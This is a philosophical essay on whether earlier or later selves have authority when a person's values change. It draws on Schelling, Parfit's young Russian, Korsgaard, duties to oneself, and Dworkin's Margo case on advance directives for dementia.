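# When a person's values change: the authority of earlier and later selves

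## What it means for an earlier and a later self to disagree

People's values change over a lifetime, and an instruction, promise or plan they made before a change sometimes conflicts with what they want now. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have all asked whether the earlier or the later wish should prevail. The question arises in everyday life as well as in hospitals. Suppose Ruth, at thirty, gives up meat because she thinks it wrong to kill animals for food. She has watched other people's convictions soften with age, so she makes two close friends promise never to serve her meat, whatever she says later. At fifty, she has thought the matter through again and no longer believes eating meat is wrong. She comes to dinner, smells the lamb, and tells her friends she releases them from the promise.

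The economist Thomas Schelling described the friends' difficulty in a pair of lectures, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982). He asked which side we are on when somebody wants our help in frustrating their own later wishes, and whether we must, or even may, keep a promise to help once that person cancels it. Most people would probably pass Ruth the lamb, but it is harder to say why, since she wanted a promise that would hold even if she later asked for it.

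We can call Ruth at thirty the earlier self and Ruth at fifty the later self without implying that they are two people. Schelling held only that people act as if two selves took turns in command, and declined to say whether there really are two. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew goes further in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021). He thinks changing preferences push us towards seeing a person as a corporate body made up of successive selves. We don't need that view to describe Ruth, who remembers the promise and is plainly the woman who asked for it.

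### New values, new facts and passing urges

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as ranking lamb above lentils. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, and it usually explains many preferences. Ruth's concern for animals, for example, once explained her choice of both food and shoes. Pettigrew uses "preference" and "value" interchangeably because the problems he discusses arise for either. "Preference change" here means a change in what someone wants or values for its own sake.

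Many changed choices involve no disagreement between earlier and later selves. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and drops the preference when she stops believing it. She wanted healthy teeth all along, and her earlier self would have made the same switch given the same information, so the two selves don't disagree about values. Similarly, if Ruth had given up meat only for the sake of her heart, and a doctor had then told her that her heart gained nothing by it, her friends could have served the lamb with a clear conscience.

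News can also change a person's values. Pettigrew mentions people whose values shift after they are diagnosed with a serious illness, perhaps because of the shock. A rough test is whether the new choice follows from the old values plus the new fact. If so, the person has learned something; otherwise, their values have probably changed.

Some economists deny that basic preferences ever change. Pettigrew illustrates their view with a person who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety. This person may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and got it from different things as their body aged. Pettigrew doubts that this kind of explanation works in general. A person who prefers a life without children, adopts a child and comes to prefer parenthood has no obvious single desire that explains both attitudes. Redescribing a moral change as learning also leaves the disagreement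 in place. Even if Ruth always wanted to act rightly and has merely corrected a mistake about animals, her earlier self would have called the correction a mistake, and the friends can't settle the matter by calling a doctor.

Temptation is a change in preferences that soon reverses. In Pettigrew's example, at one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he would rather stay off it altogether than spend thirty. Once he has logged on, he wants to spend thirty. By 1:31 he has logged off and ranks the options as he did at one o'clock.

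A preference can flip in this way without any new information. The encyclopedia describes a person who would take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. Discounting at a constant daily rate cannot produce this pattern, because each extra day's wait shrinks an apple's value by the same proportion. Psychologists have proposed hyperbolic discounting, in which that proportion falls as the delay grows. If an apple's value after t days is 1/(1 + 1.5t), one apple now is worth 1 and two tomorrow 0.8. Today, one apple on day 50 is worth about 0.013 and two on day 51 about 0.026, so the person prefers the two. When day 50 arrives, the values are again 1 and 0.8, and the person takes the single apple.

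Onlookers tend to side with the earlier self in such cases, with good reason. Schelling observes that when a friend asks us to keep him from drinking too much, we feel answerable to the sober man who made the request, because we will have to explain ourselves to him tomorrow. Ruth's earlier self is not expected to return in this way, and if her change of mind lasts, she will never thank her friends for the lentils.

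A person may also depart from an old commitment because illness has impaired their memory or understanding of it. The Alzheimer's Society's *Making sure your diet and choices are respected as you get older* warns that some lifelong vegetarians and vegans in care ask for meat because they have forgotten that they do not eat it. Carers then have to decide whether to serve it. Vegetarian for Life (2024), in *Exploring ethical dilemmas in dementia*, reports that a Swedish ethics committee chose to serve meat to Oscar, a dedicated vegan with Alzheimer's disease. Unlike Ruth, Oscar had not reconsidered the arguments. Whether his request for meat should count for less for that reason is harder to settle and depends partly on what he could still decide.

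### Capacity and advance directives

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself, and a person who has it is competent to make that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists the abilities that nearly all accounts include: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning from them. To illustrate a lack of appreciation, the entry describes an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who could repeat her surgeons' warning that she might die without an amputation, but then talked about what she would do once her feet had healed.

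The law of England and Wales has a similar test. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough.

Doctors assess capacity for one decision at one time, so a patient may have capacity for a simple decision but not a complicated one, or between doses of a sedating drug but not soon after one. The verdict has to be yes or no, because someone must make the final decision. It does not depend on whether the patient's values are common, so a patient on long-term dialysis who would rather die than continue may be competent.

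The psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert discuss a severely depressed patient who once agreed to electroconvulsive therapy, benefited from it, and now refuses it out of fear. Her refusal fits what she currently cares about most, but they would still count it as irrational by the standard of how most reasonable people would judge. Many theorists object that such a standard lets majority values override unusual ones. This objection is especially strong when a person's values have changed, because if a surprising enough change of mind counted as incapacity, the later self would lose every serious disagreement by definition.

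An advance directive is an instruction a competent person gives about how others should treat them after they lose capacity. Some people use one only to name a surrogate to decide for them. Others write what is often called a living will, stating which treatments they would accept or refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a request not to prolong life in a persistent vegetative state. Some philosophers regard such documents as exercises of precedent autonomy, the claimed right of a competent person to govern their own later, incompetent life.

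English law grants a limited version of that power. Under sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an adult with capacity may refuse a specified treatment in advance. The refusal applies only once they have lost the capacity to consent to the treatment, and it then has the same effect as a refusal made with capacity at the time. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. While they have capacity, they can withdraw the refusal at any time, and need not do so in writing. The refusal also lapses if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances they did not foresee have arisen and would have changed their mind. This last rule, like the toothpaste example, deals with new facts.

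In *Advance Decisions* (2026), a discussion paper on these sections, the barrister Alex Ruck Keene draws out two consequences. First, nobody can use an advance decision to demand a treatment; a request counts only as evidence of past wishes. Second, a refusal may bind doctors even if the patient, now without capacity, indicates that they do not want it to.

Advance instructions about food are less binding. Vegetarian for Life's *Loss of capacity and requests for meat* tells carers that they cannot ignore a resident's current wishes and that an advance plan cannot be completely fixed, though the plan may give them the confidence to question a request for meat. It suggests mock meat as a compromise.

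### Four grounds of authority

Ruth at fifty has an obvious advantage over Ruth at thirty because she is the one choosing now. Under ordinary decision theory, people should do what they most prefer at the time of choice. Pettigrew considers a rival rule, resolute choice, under which a person should pick the plan they currently like best and then follow it exactly. He objects that anyone who adopted a plan for their whole life could never act on a new preference, and he sees no reason to give the past that much control. But every self is the present one at some time. Ruth was also the one choosing when she extracted the promise, and her choice was about dinners like this one. The fact that Ruth at fifty is choosing now therefore does not show which of the two choices about the lamb should prevail.

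An earlier choice can have authority over a later one because the person had full capacity when she made it. Defenders of advance directives often argue that the earlier self's superior abilities entitle her to make decisions for the later one. This argument does not apply to Ruth at fifty, because both selves are competent. If she had dementia at eighty, it would be the main support for the promise.

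It also matters who will live with the result. Ruth at fifty will eat the lamb or watch the others eat it, while Ruth at thirty will do neither. How much this weighs depends on what is at stake. The philosopher Ben Davies, himself committed to an ethical diet, notes that a vegan meal often does a patient with dementia no harm, but that the harm becomes serious if she will eat only the foods she used to abhor (*Diet, Changing Desires, and Dementia*). The self who lives with the result is not always the one now asking. A drunk man who gives his money away leaves the loss to his sober self. Schelling cautions that he writes only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed has no part in the judging.

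Finally, a self may claim to speak for the person's deepest or longest-held values. Ruth kept to her diet for most of two decades and has wanted lamb for only a few months. But a person's longest-held values may not be the deepest, as when a convert gives up the faith of a lifetime. One way to measure depth is to ask which preferences a person would prefer to have. Pettigrew replies that these higher-order preferences tend to change along with the others. Ruth may be glad at fifty to have lost a scruple that she would have been appalled to lose at thirty.

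At fifty, Ruth can appeal to her present choice and to the fact that she is the one eating the dinner. Her earlier self can appeal to the length of her commitment. Both selves are capable of deciding, so capacity favours neither. At eighty, with dementia, Ruth still asks for the lamb and would still enjoy it, but she was better able to decide when she made the promise, which is a reason to keep it. Counting the reasons on each side won't settle either case, because they may not carry equal weight. Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the selves' values, which leaves open how much weight each self should get.

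### How cases differ

Whether the later self is competent matters most in law, where it is almost decisive. An English patient can cancel her own advance decision only if she has capacity. Competence is less decisive morally. Schelling opens with a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg, though Ahab begs them to stop. Schelling insists that Ahab understood the stakes as well as anyone until the iron touched him, and he expects us to agree that the sailors were right.

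Ahab's change differs from Ruth's in how long it lasts. He stops pleading when the pain ends, and afterwards he bears the men no grudge. Ruth's new view may last for the rest of her life. Her friends cannot know at the table whether it will, though months of settled conviction are better evidence that it will last than one evening's appetite.

The cause of the change also matters. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child he firmly did not want. He comes to love the child and, when he learns of the methods, says he is glad they worked. His approval is sincere, but the manipulation helped to produce it, so it is poor evidence that the government respected his autonomy. Someone who joins the police expecting to become more conformist has at least chosen that influence. Ruth's friends have less reason for suspicion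 if she changed her mind by reading and reflection than if a new partner mocked her into it.

A mistake does less harm if it can be reversed. Ruth can eat lamb tonight and go back to lentils tomorrow. Schelling thinks we should stop a drunk friend from giving all his money away or joining the foreign legion, because the friend cannot easily undo either in the morning. This is an argument for delay, and it works only when waiting leaves both choices open. It does not apply to Ahab, because his wound needed immediate treatment.

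Other people and animals may also have a stake. Davies says that he doesn't eat meat because animals have rights, and that it would still be wrong for him to eat it if he changed his mind. If he is right about animals, Ruth's friends have a reason to refuse her the lamb whichever self has authority over her diet. But that reason does not depend on the promise, and it is equally a reason to cook lentils for every other guest.

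## The young Russian who binds his older self

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind and asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband from then on as only "his corrupted later self". Ruth's friends, by contrast, never doubted that the woman at the table was the woman who had asked for the promise.

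By middle age his ideals have faded. He asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from the promise. Parfit thinks she might plausibly regard herself as still bound by it. It may seem to her that she has obligations to two different people, and that doing what her husband now asks would betray the young man she loved and married.

### Connectedness and successive selves

Parfit's reading of the case draws on his account of what makes someone the same person over time. Many people assume that identity is all or nothing, so any future person must be either wholly me or wholly someone else. Parfit calls this the Simple View in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), an earlier paper that contains the first version of the Russian's story. He prefers a Complex View, on which being the same person consists only in bodily and psychological links. He compares a person to a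 nation. Once we know how far the Norman Conquest disrupted England's people and political system, there is no separate fact to discover about whether the old nation survived.

The links that matter here are psychological, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a trait of character. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links like these between a person at one time and the same person at another, and it comes in degrees. Psychological continuity needs only a chain of such links. If a woman can't now remember a certain day last spring, she has no direct memory link to it. But if on every day since then she could remember the day before, her memory is continuous back to that day. A man of ninety may be continuous in this way with the boy he was at ten and have hardly any direct connection to him.

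For Parfit, the boy and the old man are still the same person, but the connections between them can be strong or weak, just as a parent and a remote cousin are both relatives but one is much closer. Where a marked change of character or conviction has left the connections weak, he thinks we may naturally speak of an earlier and a later self. He quotes a passage of fiction in which Nadya, who has waited fourteen years for her husband, expects a stranger with his name to walk in. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly, 2008), which defends Parfit against critics influenced by Kant, repeats his warning that we should talk this way only about sharp discontinuities.

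Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes some moral claims more plausible, since no moral conclusion strictly follows from it. He reasons that a morally important fact may deserve less weight when it holds to a lesser degree. He imagines a ninety-year-old man, a worthy winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Perhaps this man no longer deserves punishment. Parfit uses the Russian's story to apply the same idea to promises.

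### The argument for refusing the husband

Set out in steps, the wife's case for refusing runs as follows.

1. Only the person who received a promise can release its maker from it.
2. The young man received the wife's promise.
3. The middle-aged man is, in the sense that matters for promises, someone else.
4. So the middle-aged man cannot release her.

The wife promised to refuse this very request, but Parfit denies that this wording alone prevents her husband from releasing her. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit says most of us believe that a person of sound mind can likewise always waive a promise made to him, whatever its content. We may refuse a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he told us to withhold, and Odysseus's crew may leave him tied to the mast, but only because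 addiction or temptation clouds the judgement of the man asking. Parfit stipulates that the Russian's judgement is not clouded. The wife therefore needs another reason to think that her husband can't release her, and she has one if she regards him as a later self, distinct from the young man she made the promise to.

This is open to challenge. An army treats the latest order as final because generals have to respond to events. A man who wants protection from his own second thoughts has a different need, and a friend or a wife may be able to meet it. If his wife can, she can rightly refuse his later request while still thinking him the same man, and the story doesn't support the idea of successive selves. If she can't, Ruth's friends may serve the lamb, since Ruth never suggested that she would become someone else.

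Releasing the wife from her promise would also leave open what she should do, since she would be free to consent but not obliged to. The document gives her a say of her own, and she might refuse simply because she thinks the peasants should have the land.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, complicates the claim that the young man received the promise. The wife gave her word to her young husband, Beck points out, and not only to the socialist in him. The husband has lost his ideals but kept many of his memories, traits and projects. Beck argues that if connectedness comes in degrees, so does his entitlement to release her from the promise, and he still has some of it.

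Beck also asks how much the wife has changed. Presumably some twenty years have passed, and Parfit remarks that he remembers little of his own life twenty years before he wrote the book. On his account, a promise may bind its maker less as her connections to the self who made it weaken. Careful wording can protect the person who receives a promise, because the maker can promise to help that person and all their later selves. It is much less clear that people can make promises on behalf of their own later selves, any more than on behalf of their neighbours. So the wife may also have become a new self, who owes the young man nothing. Parfit can answer that he has in mind a rare case in which one person changes much more than the other, and Beck accepts that only the husband has lost his ideals. Even so, her obligation will have weakened somewhat, while his power to release her from it has partly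 survived, and Beck sees no way to tell whether the two offset each other.

The case for calling the middle-aged man someone else depends partly on how we measure connectedness. Anomaly takes it to depend on how many links hold, not how vivid each one is, so a man who drops his politics but keeps most of his memories and habits has lost rather little. Parfit's 1973 paper also counts the strength of connections, which helps the case, but we would still have to give the lost ideals a great deal of extra weight. The reason given in the story is that the young man called them essential. His word is good evidence of what he cared about at the time, but it can't decide who may release his wife from her promise twenty years later, just as the older man couldn't decide it by announcing that the ideals had never mattered.

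Parfit considers the worry that people might invent new selves whenever it suited them. If a man says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, others can plausibly reply that he did it. The wife is sincere and has not chosen her belief. To her, it is truer to say that the young man has in a sense ceased to exist than that he and her husband are the same person. This explains well why she feels loyal to someone who is no longer there, but it gives less support to the claim that her husband cannot release her from her promise. A different woman married to the same man might have seen one husband who grew cautious with age, and his power to cancel a promise should hardly depend on which woman he married.

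Beck argues that if the older man really is someone else, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. One self cannot commit another, so the young man could rightfully sign away only the land that his present self would inherit. Parfit can't treat the two as separate when the older man tries to release his wife but not when the younger man signs the document.

The force of this depends on when the Russian inherits the estates. If he inherits while he is still a socialist, he gives away his own land, and his later self is like a son whose father left everything to charity. If he inherits after his ideals have faded, he loses the land under a document he no longer agrees to. Elsewhere in the book, Parfit says that we ought to prevent people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. On that principle, the wife might have a duty to side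 with her middle-aged husband, unless the good done to the peasants justified his loss.

Beck also argues that if the loss of the ideals resembles a death, the wife is a widow and her marriage vow has lapsed, so there is no wife to give the consent the document requires. Parfit says only that such changes are like death in certain ways, so he could reply that marriage and inheritance belong to the whole person, while promises belong to a single self. He would then need to explain why the man who is still her husband, and still the heir, is no longer the man she made her promise to.

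### Predicting and deciding

Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes her identical to the person who will occupy her body later, but she thinks she still has practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent. To act at all, someone with one body has to settle the conflicts among her desires, and most of what she cares about, such as a career or a friendship, takes years. Korsgaard therefore adjusts Parfit's comparison of people to nations. A nation is a group with a shared history. Its citizens can form a state by adopting a way to make decisions together, and for practical purposes a state has a more definite identity than a nation.

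She also distinguishes two standpoints that Kant thought we can take on ourselves. From the theoretical standpoint we explain and predict what people do, ourselves included. From the practical standpoint we choose. This distinction supports the criticism that the young Russian is predicting something that is his to decide. Whether he still wants to give the land away at forty-five will depend partly on the company he keeps and on how honestly he answers the arguments he meets. Yet he treats the loss of his ideals as something outside his control and leaves his wife to deal with it.

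Korsgaard's view would also put the boundary between selves in a different place. She holds that a person can change drastically and remain the same agent, provided the changes result from her own actions or from reactions for which she is responsible. Changes that come wholly from outside, as when a hypothetical surgeon rewires her brain, can make her a different agent. If the Russian managed the estates for ten years, thought hard about what he saw, and concluded that his plan would ruin the peasants, he would be the same man and could release his wife. Korsgaard also holds that beliefs a person has actively arrived at are more truly her own than beliefs that have persisted unexamined. A socialism he picked up from fellow students might therefore be less his own than a conservatism he reasoned his way into. It is less clear whether he would be the same man if comfort and flattery wore his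 ideals away, and Korsgaard admits that it can be hard to tell changes people make from changes they undergo.

A defender of Parfit can reply that choices depend on predictions. Anomaly observes that he relies on beliefs about where the trains go when he decides which one to take to Brooklyn, and he sees no reason to exclude beliefs about what he himself will be like. A man diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease may reasonably plan for a future self to whom he will be only partly connected. Similarly, a young man who has watched other heirs lose their principles would be foolish to ignore what he has seen. Signing the document is itself a decision about the land, and he can sign it and still work at keeping his ideals. Korsgaard's criticism applies if he signs instead of trying to keep his ideals, or if he says he will have ceased to exist in order to disown in advance a man he will have helped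 to make.

Anomaly also argues that the practical case for unity covers less than a lifetime. Friendships and projects need people who last for months or years, and many end long before death, so they don't show that someone must treat her whole life as one agent's. He adds, using the Russian as his example, that the prospect of becoming alien to oneself may justifiably guide a decision now. This justifies the young man's caution but doesn't settle whether the older man may undo what his younger self did. On that question, Korsgaard's account favours the older man whenever he reached his new views for himself.

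### A young conservative

In the 1973 version, the young man asks his wife to regard her future husband "only as his later self". The book adds the word "corrupted". The story seems easier to accept if we think the young man is right about the land and his older self has grown worse.

We can check this by reversing the case. A young conservative expects to inherit vast estates. He believes that each generation should hold the family's land in trust for the next, and he fears that he will be won over to socialism, as several of his friends have been. He signs a document forbidding him to give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, and tells her that if he lost his loyalty to the family, he would no longer exist. In middle age, after years of reading, he asks her to let him revoke the document so that he can give the land to the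 peasants.

Every step of the argument still applies. The young man received the promise, his convictions have changed just as much, and his wife may miss the man she married just as keenly. So if the first wife may refuse, the second may too. Yet many readers who sympathised with the first wife will want the second to sign.

Those readers are responding to something besides the difference between selves. They may admire the socialist's ideals, or they may care about what the peasants stand to gain. Small changes to the story can separate these motives. Suppose the young man gives the land away only to spite his father, and regrets it in middle age. Anyone who still hopes the wife will refuse is thinking of the peasants. Suppose instead that his motives are generous, but the estates are so indebted that the peasants would gain nothing from them. Then most of the pressure on the wife to refuse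 disappears. Perhaps some remains, because she gave her word to a man she loved about the thing he cared about most. Parfit's account explains this remaining pressure, which the conservative's wife would feel just as much. It is hard to judge how strong it is in the original story, where sympathy for the peasants is also a reason to refuse.

Sebo's *The Just Soul* offers a way to judge between selves that doesn't depend on whose ideals are better. He imagines an early-rising poet and a hard-drinking punk musician called Doug. A scientist puts them into one body, which the poet controls by day and Doug by night, and then gives them shared memories, many shared desires and finally a single life story. Sebo argues that even then they owe each other a fair compromise and may restrain each other only to enforce it, because they have different ideas of a good life and must share the means of living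 it.

On this approach, both Russian documents look unfair because each gives one self everything he wants, and dividing the land might be better. But the poet and Doug both have reason to bargain because they take turns and each can make the other miserable, whereas the young Russian never returns to claim his half. A settlement between his two selves would also leave out the peasants, who have more at stake in the size of the gift than either self.

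### Promises to oneself

If the young man leaves his wife out of it and simply promises himself that he will give away the land, the same person who wants to escape the promise can also cancel it. Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign cannot be subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any that trouble him. Schaab's *Binding Oneself* sets out the general argument: if we had duties to ourselves, we could release ourselves from them, but nobody can have a duty from which he can release himself, so we have no duties to ourselves. The philosopher Paul Schofield compares someone under such a duty to a prisoner who holds the keys to her own handcuffs.

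According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, Kant's solution was to divide the mind so that one part binds another. The notes question whether this division is necessary, since a person can pinch herself without being two people. The analogy shows that one person can both perform an action and be its object, but it does not explain how an obligation to oneself can be binding.

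Schofield thinks that one person lasts through a whole life but occupies different perspectives as her interests and ends change. Schaab gives the example of a writer who wants to play video games today but would miss a deadline and regret it in two months. According to Schofield, the writer may owe it to his future self to work now. He can't release himself from that duty today, because he could do so only from the perspective he will have in two months. Duties to past selves work similarly. The middle-aged Russian might owe it to his younger self to give up the land, and he couldn't cancel that duty because he no longer has his younger self's perspective. This gives the young man much of what he wanted without implying that he has died.

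Schaab finds serious problems here because what we do now affects which perspective we later have. Working on the paper might have made the writer so tired of it that he stopped caring about the deadline. If so, he later cares about the deadline only because he played the games, and it is hard to say that playing them set back his interest in meeting it. Similarly, if the Russian gives away his estates early enough, he may never develop the landowner's outlook that would have led him to object.

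Another problem is that duties between selves seem to forbid too much if they resemble duties between people. It is usually wrong to put one person through painful surgery to spare several others a larger total of smaller pains. But a patient can reasonably choose a painful operation next month to avoid years of discomfort.

Schaab also doubts that anyone could be released from such a duty, because a past self would have had to grant release before there was anyone to release, and a future self can grant it only after the time to act has passed. This is the most serious difficulty for the Russian. If nobody can cancel his duty to his younger self, whatever he felt most strongly about at twenty-five may govern him until he dies, which is what Pettigrew disliked about resolute choice. The young man could soften the duty by declaring at the outset that an honest change of mind would release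 his older self from the promise, but he fears such a change.

Schaab's own proposal is that we owe these duties to our present selves, and that releasing ourselves from them is harder than it sounds. Suppose I have promised to drive a friend home from the airport, and I know she would let me off if I rang. Until I ring, I still have to go. Schaab also draws on the philosopher Yuliya Kanygina, who holds that people release themselves only by a choice they endorse on reflection. On her view, a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from his duty to avoid self-harm, but a leading scientist has if he does the same after weighing the danger against a possible breakthrough.

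If this is right, a promise to himself could restrain a middle-aged Russian who has only come to like being rich, but not one who has thought again about the land and changed his mind, as Ruth did about animals. The young man wanted protection against both changes, so he needed a document that someone else could refuse to revoke.

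## Margo's directive: Dworkin's argument for the earlier self

The young Russian needed his wife's help because a competent man can cancel his own instructions. A woman with advanced dementia usually can't, at least in English law, so a document she signed years ago may still bind her doctors even when she would no longer sign it. Philosophers have argued about this mostly through the case of Margo, a real woman with an imaginary directive.

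In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, wrote a column in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* about a woman with Alzheimer's disease named Margo. *Losing persons* (Milford, 2025) gives her age as 55. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) says that she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and seemed unable to remember people's names. She painted in warm and rosy colours, according to *Dementia, Decision-Making, and the Modern (Adult) Guardianship Paradigm* (Hall, 2015). Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known". He wondered how she kept any sense of herself when she could form no new memories and was fast losing the old ones.

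The cheerful painter was real, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin invented her directive and the earlier Margo who dreaded such a life. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he supposed that Margo had signed a formal document while competent. It directed that, if she developed Alzheimer's disease, doctors should not treat her for any other life-threatening illness, or even that someone should then kill her as quickly and painlessly as possible. Later writers usually give her pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

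Ruth at fifty tells her friends that she wants the lamb, but Margo's later self may never have said anything about living or dying. Her carers would have to infer from her obvious enjoyment that she wants to go on living. Before Firlik published his account of Margo, Dworkin (1986) considered a harder version in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, in which the patient pleads for the treatment he once refused. That article also contains the fullest statement of the argument from autonomy.

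Dworkin assumes throughout that Margo is still the same person after becoming demented. He sides with her earlier self because her life includes both stages, whereas the Russian told his wife to side with his earlier self because the older man would be someone else. If the earlier Margo and the woman who now paints contentedly were two people, the directive would be one woman's order about how to treat another, and Dworkin accepts that he would then have to abandon many of his conclusions.

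### What autonomy is for

One reason to respect a decision that looks bad for the person who makes it is that people generally know their own good better than anyone else does. On this view, which Dworkin calls the evidentiary view, people who feel sure that someone else is making a mistake are usually wrong, so patients will do better in the long run if doctors always let them decide.

On this view, we listen to people because they know what is good for them, so Margo's directive counts for little. She was healthy when she wrote it and had never experienced dementia, which was bound to change her desires. We also have little reason to defer to her present choices, because she can no longer reason about her treatment and her doctors probably can.

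Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because we let people do what they think is bad for them. Many smokers agree they would be better off quitting. A patient may refuse treatment he knows he needs so that someone else can have it. Neither claims to know his own good better than his doctor, yet we think both are entitled to choose. A defender of the view could reply that officials with the power to stop foolish choices would soon stop sensible ones too. That may explain why we leave smokers alone, but it seems a strange explanation of why we respect the patient's choice, since he didn't refuse treatment for his own good.

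Dworkin thinks that autonomy protects people's power to shape their lives by their own values. He calls this the integrity view. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion may die for a belief that his doctors think false, but the refusal is part of the life he has chosen to lead. People have a right to autonomy even if they act inconsistently, as when someone fanatical about his health goes on smoking. They also keep that right if they waste the power to direct their lives.

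The integrity view supports precedent autonomy because a life includes its last years. A woman who has always valued her independence may care a great deal whether her life ends in a long period of dependence, even if she won't be able to mind it by then. When she signs a directive, she is deciding what sort of life she wants to have led. Her ignorance of how dementia will feel matters much less than on the evidentiary view, because she isn't trying to predict what she will enjoy.

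1. The right to autonomy protects a competent person's power to shape her whole life by her own values.
2. How others treat her once she has dementia affects the shape of that life.
3. So she exercises the right when she decides, while competent, how they should treat her then.
4. Only a later decision made with the same power can cancel that one.
5. Margo lost the power before she changed her mind.
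6. So respect for her autonomy requires her carers to follow the directive.

The power in the fifth step is the ability to see one's decisions as parts of a life organised around one's convictions, which is broader than the capacity to make one particular decision. A woman who cannot follow a complicated treatment plan might still have this power. Dworkin would leave someone with mild dementia in charge of her life if her choices were reasonably stable and in keeping with her earlier character, but not if her demands systematically contradicted one another. Occasional lucid spells would not restore her authority, because directing a life requires an ability that lasts.

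Dworkin adds that a patient has "perhaps" lost the power if her choices are radically at odds with the values of her earlier life. His argument would be better without this suggestion, because it treats the later self's disagreement as evidence that she isn't entitled to disagree. A religious convert might fail the same test. Dworkin can rely instead on Margo's loss of any sense of her life as a whole, but how much she has lost is open to dispute. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, points out that Dworkin says he will discuss only the last stage of Alzheimer's disease, while his examples look more like its middle stage. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that such patients can still hold values.

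### The Jehovah's Witness who asks for blood

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. To defend it, Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood even if he later asks for it out of weakness. When he later needs a transfusion to survive, he pleads for one while fully competent. Dworkin thinks respect for his autonomy does not require anyone to hold him to the document.

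There are two ways to explain why the Witness's later wish takes priority. One is that a person's present wishes always take priority, and past decisions are only evidence of them. If so, precedent autonomy is an illusion, and Margo's directive lapses once it is clear that she wants to live. The other is that the Witness is still in charge of his life and has made a new decision about it. He may be giving way to fear, but Dworkin holds that at least some people who abandon their convictions under great temptation are still exercising autonomy.

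To choose between these explanations, Dworkin changes the story. The accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged the Witness, and in that state he demands blood. If he gets it, he will recover his senses and be appalled, because he believes the transfusion was much worse for him than death. Dworkin thinks giving him the blood would violate his autonomy, even though he wants it at the time. A present wish is therefore not always enough to cancel an earlier decision.

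Dworkin argues that the doctors should refuse the deranged man's request because he lacks the power to change his mind, not because he will be appalled later. He supports this with a third version of the case, in which the Witness is competent and pleads for blood, and everyone is confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin would still give him the blood. He thinks the deranged man's later horror only confirms that he hadn't changed his mind while he could.

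The examples don't fully support that conclusion. They show that future regret isn't enough to defeat a competent man's plea, but not that incapacity is enough without future regret, because the deranged Witness will recover. His doctors will then have to explain themselves to him, much as Schelling expected to answer to his sober friend in the morning. Margo will never recover and reproach anyone for giving her antibiotics. A proper test of Dworkin's principle needs a Witness who will stay deranged for the rest of his life and enjoy it. Some people will be just as certain that he should not have the blood, but anyone who hesitates also has reason to hesitate about withholding Margo's antibiotics.

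Schelling thought the sailors were right to hold Captain Ahab down despite his pleas. But if Ahab, like the competent Witness, was still in charge of his life, Dworkin's principle seems to require them to let go. Dworkin could say that extreme pain takes away a person's ability to act on his convictions even when it leaves his understanding intact. He would then have to explain why the fear of imminent death doesn't do the same to the Witness.

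Precedent autonomy applies to few patients, because it requires that the patient actually made a decision with circumstances like the present ones in mind. Dworkin mentions a Massachusetts family who persuaded a judge to end a man's care by showing that he had been vigorous and had loved physical activities he could no longer manage. Such evidence may help to show what would be best for a patient, but Dworkin denies that it is a decision. If relatives could decide for the man by asking what would suit his character, they would be shaping his life for him. Dworkin invented Margo's directive, and without it precedent autonomy gives no reason to withhold her antibiotics.

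### Experiential and critical interests

Dworkin's other argument, about what would be best for Margo, depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. *Eudaimonia and well-being* gives the examples of eating when hungry and feeling the warmth of a heater on a cold day. Milford adds that one person may enjoy opera and another sport without either being mistaken, because such things are good for people just when they feel good. Margo has many experiential interests, some of which her painting and her novel satisfy.

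A person's critical interests are interests in the things they think make their life good as a whole. Family ties, achievements and courage are common examples. Carter quotes Dworkin as saying that satisfying these interests makes people's lives "genuinely better", which suggests that people can be wrong about what their critical interests are.

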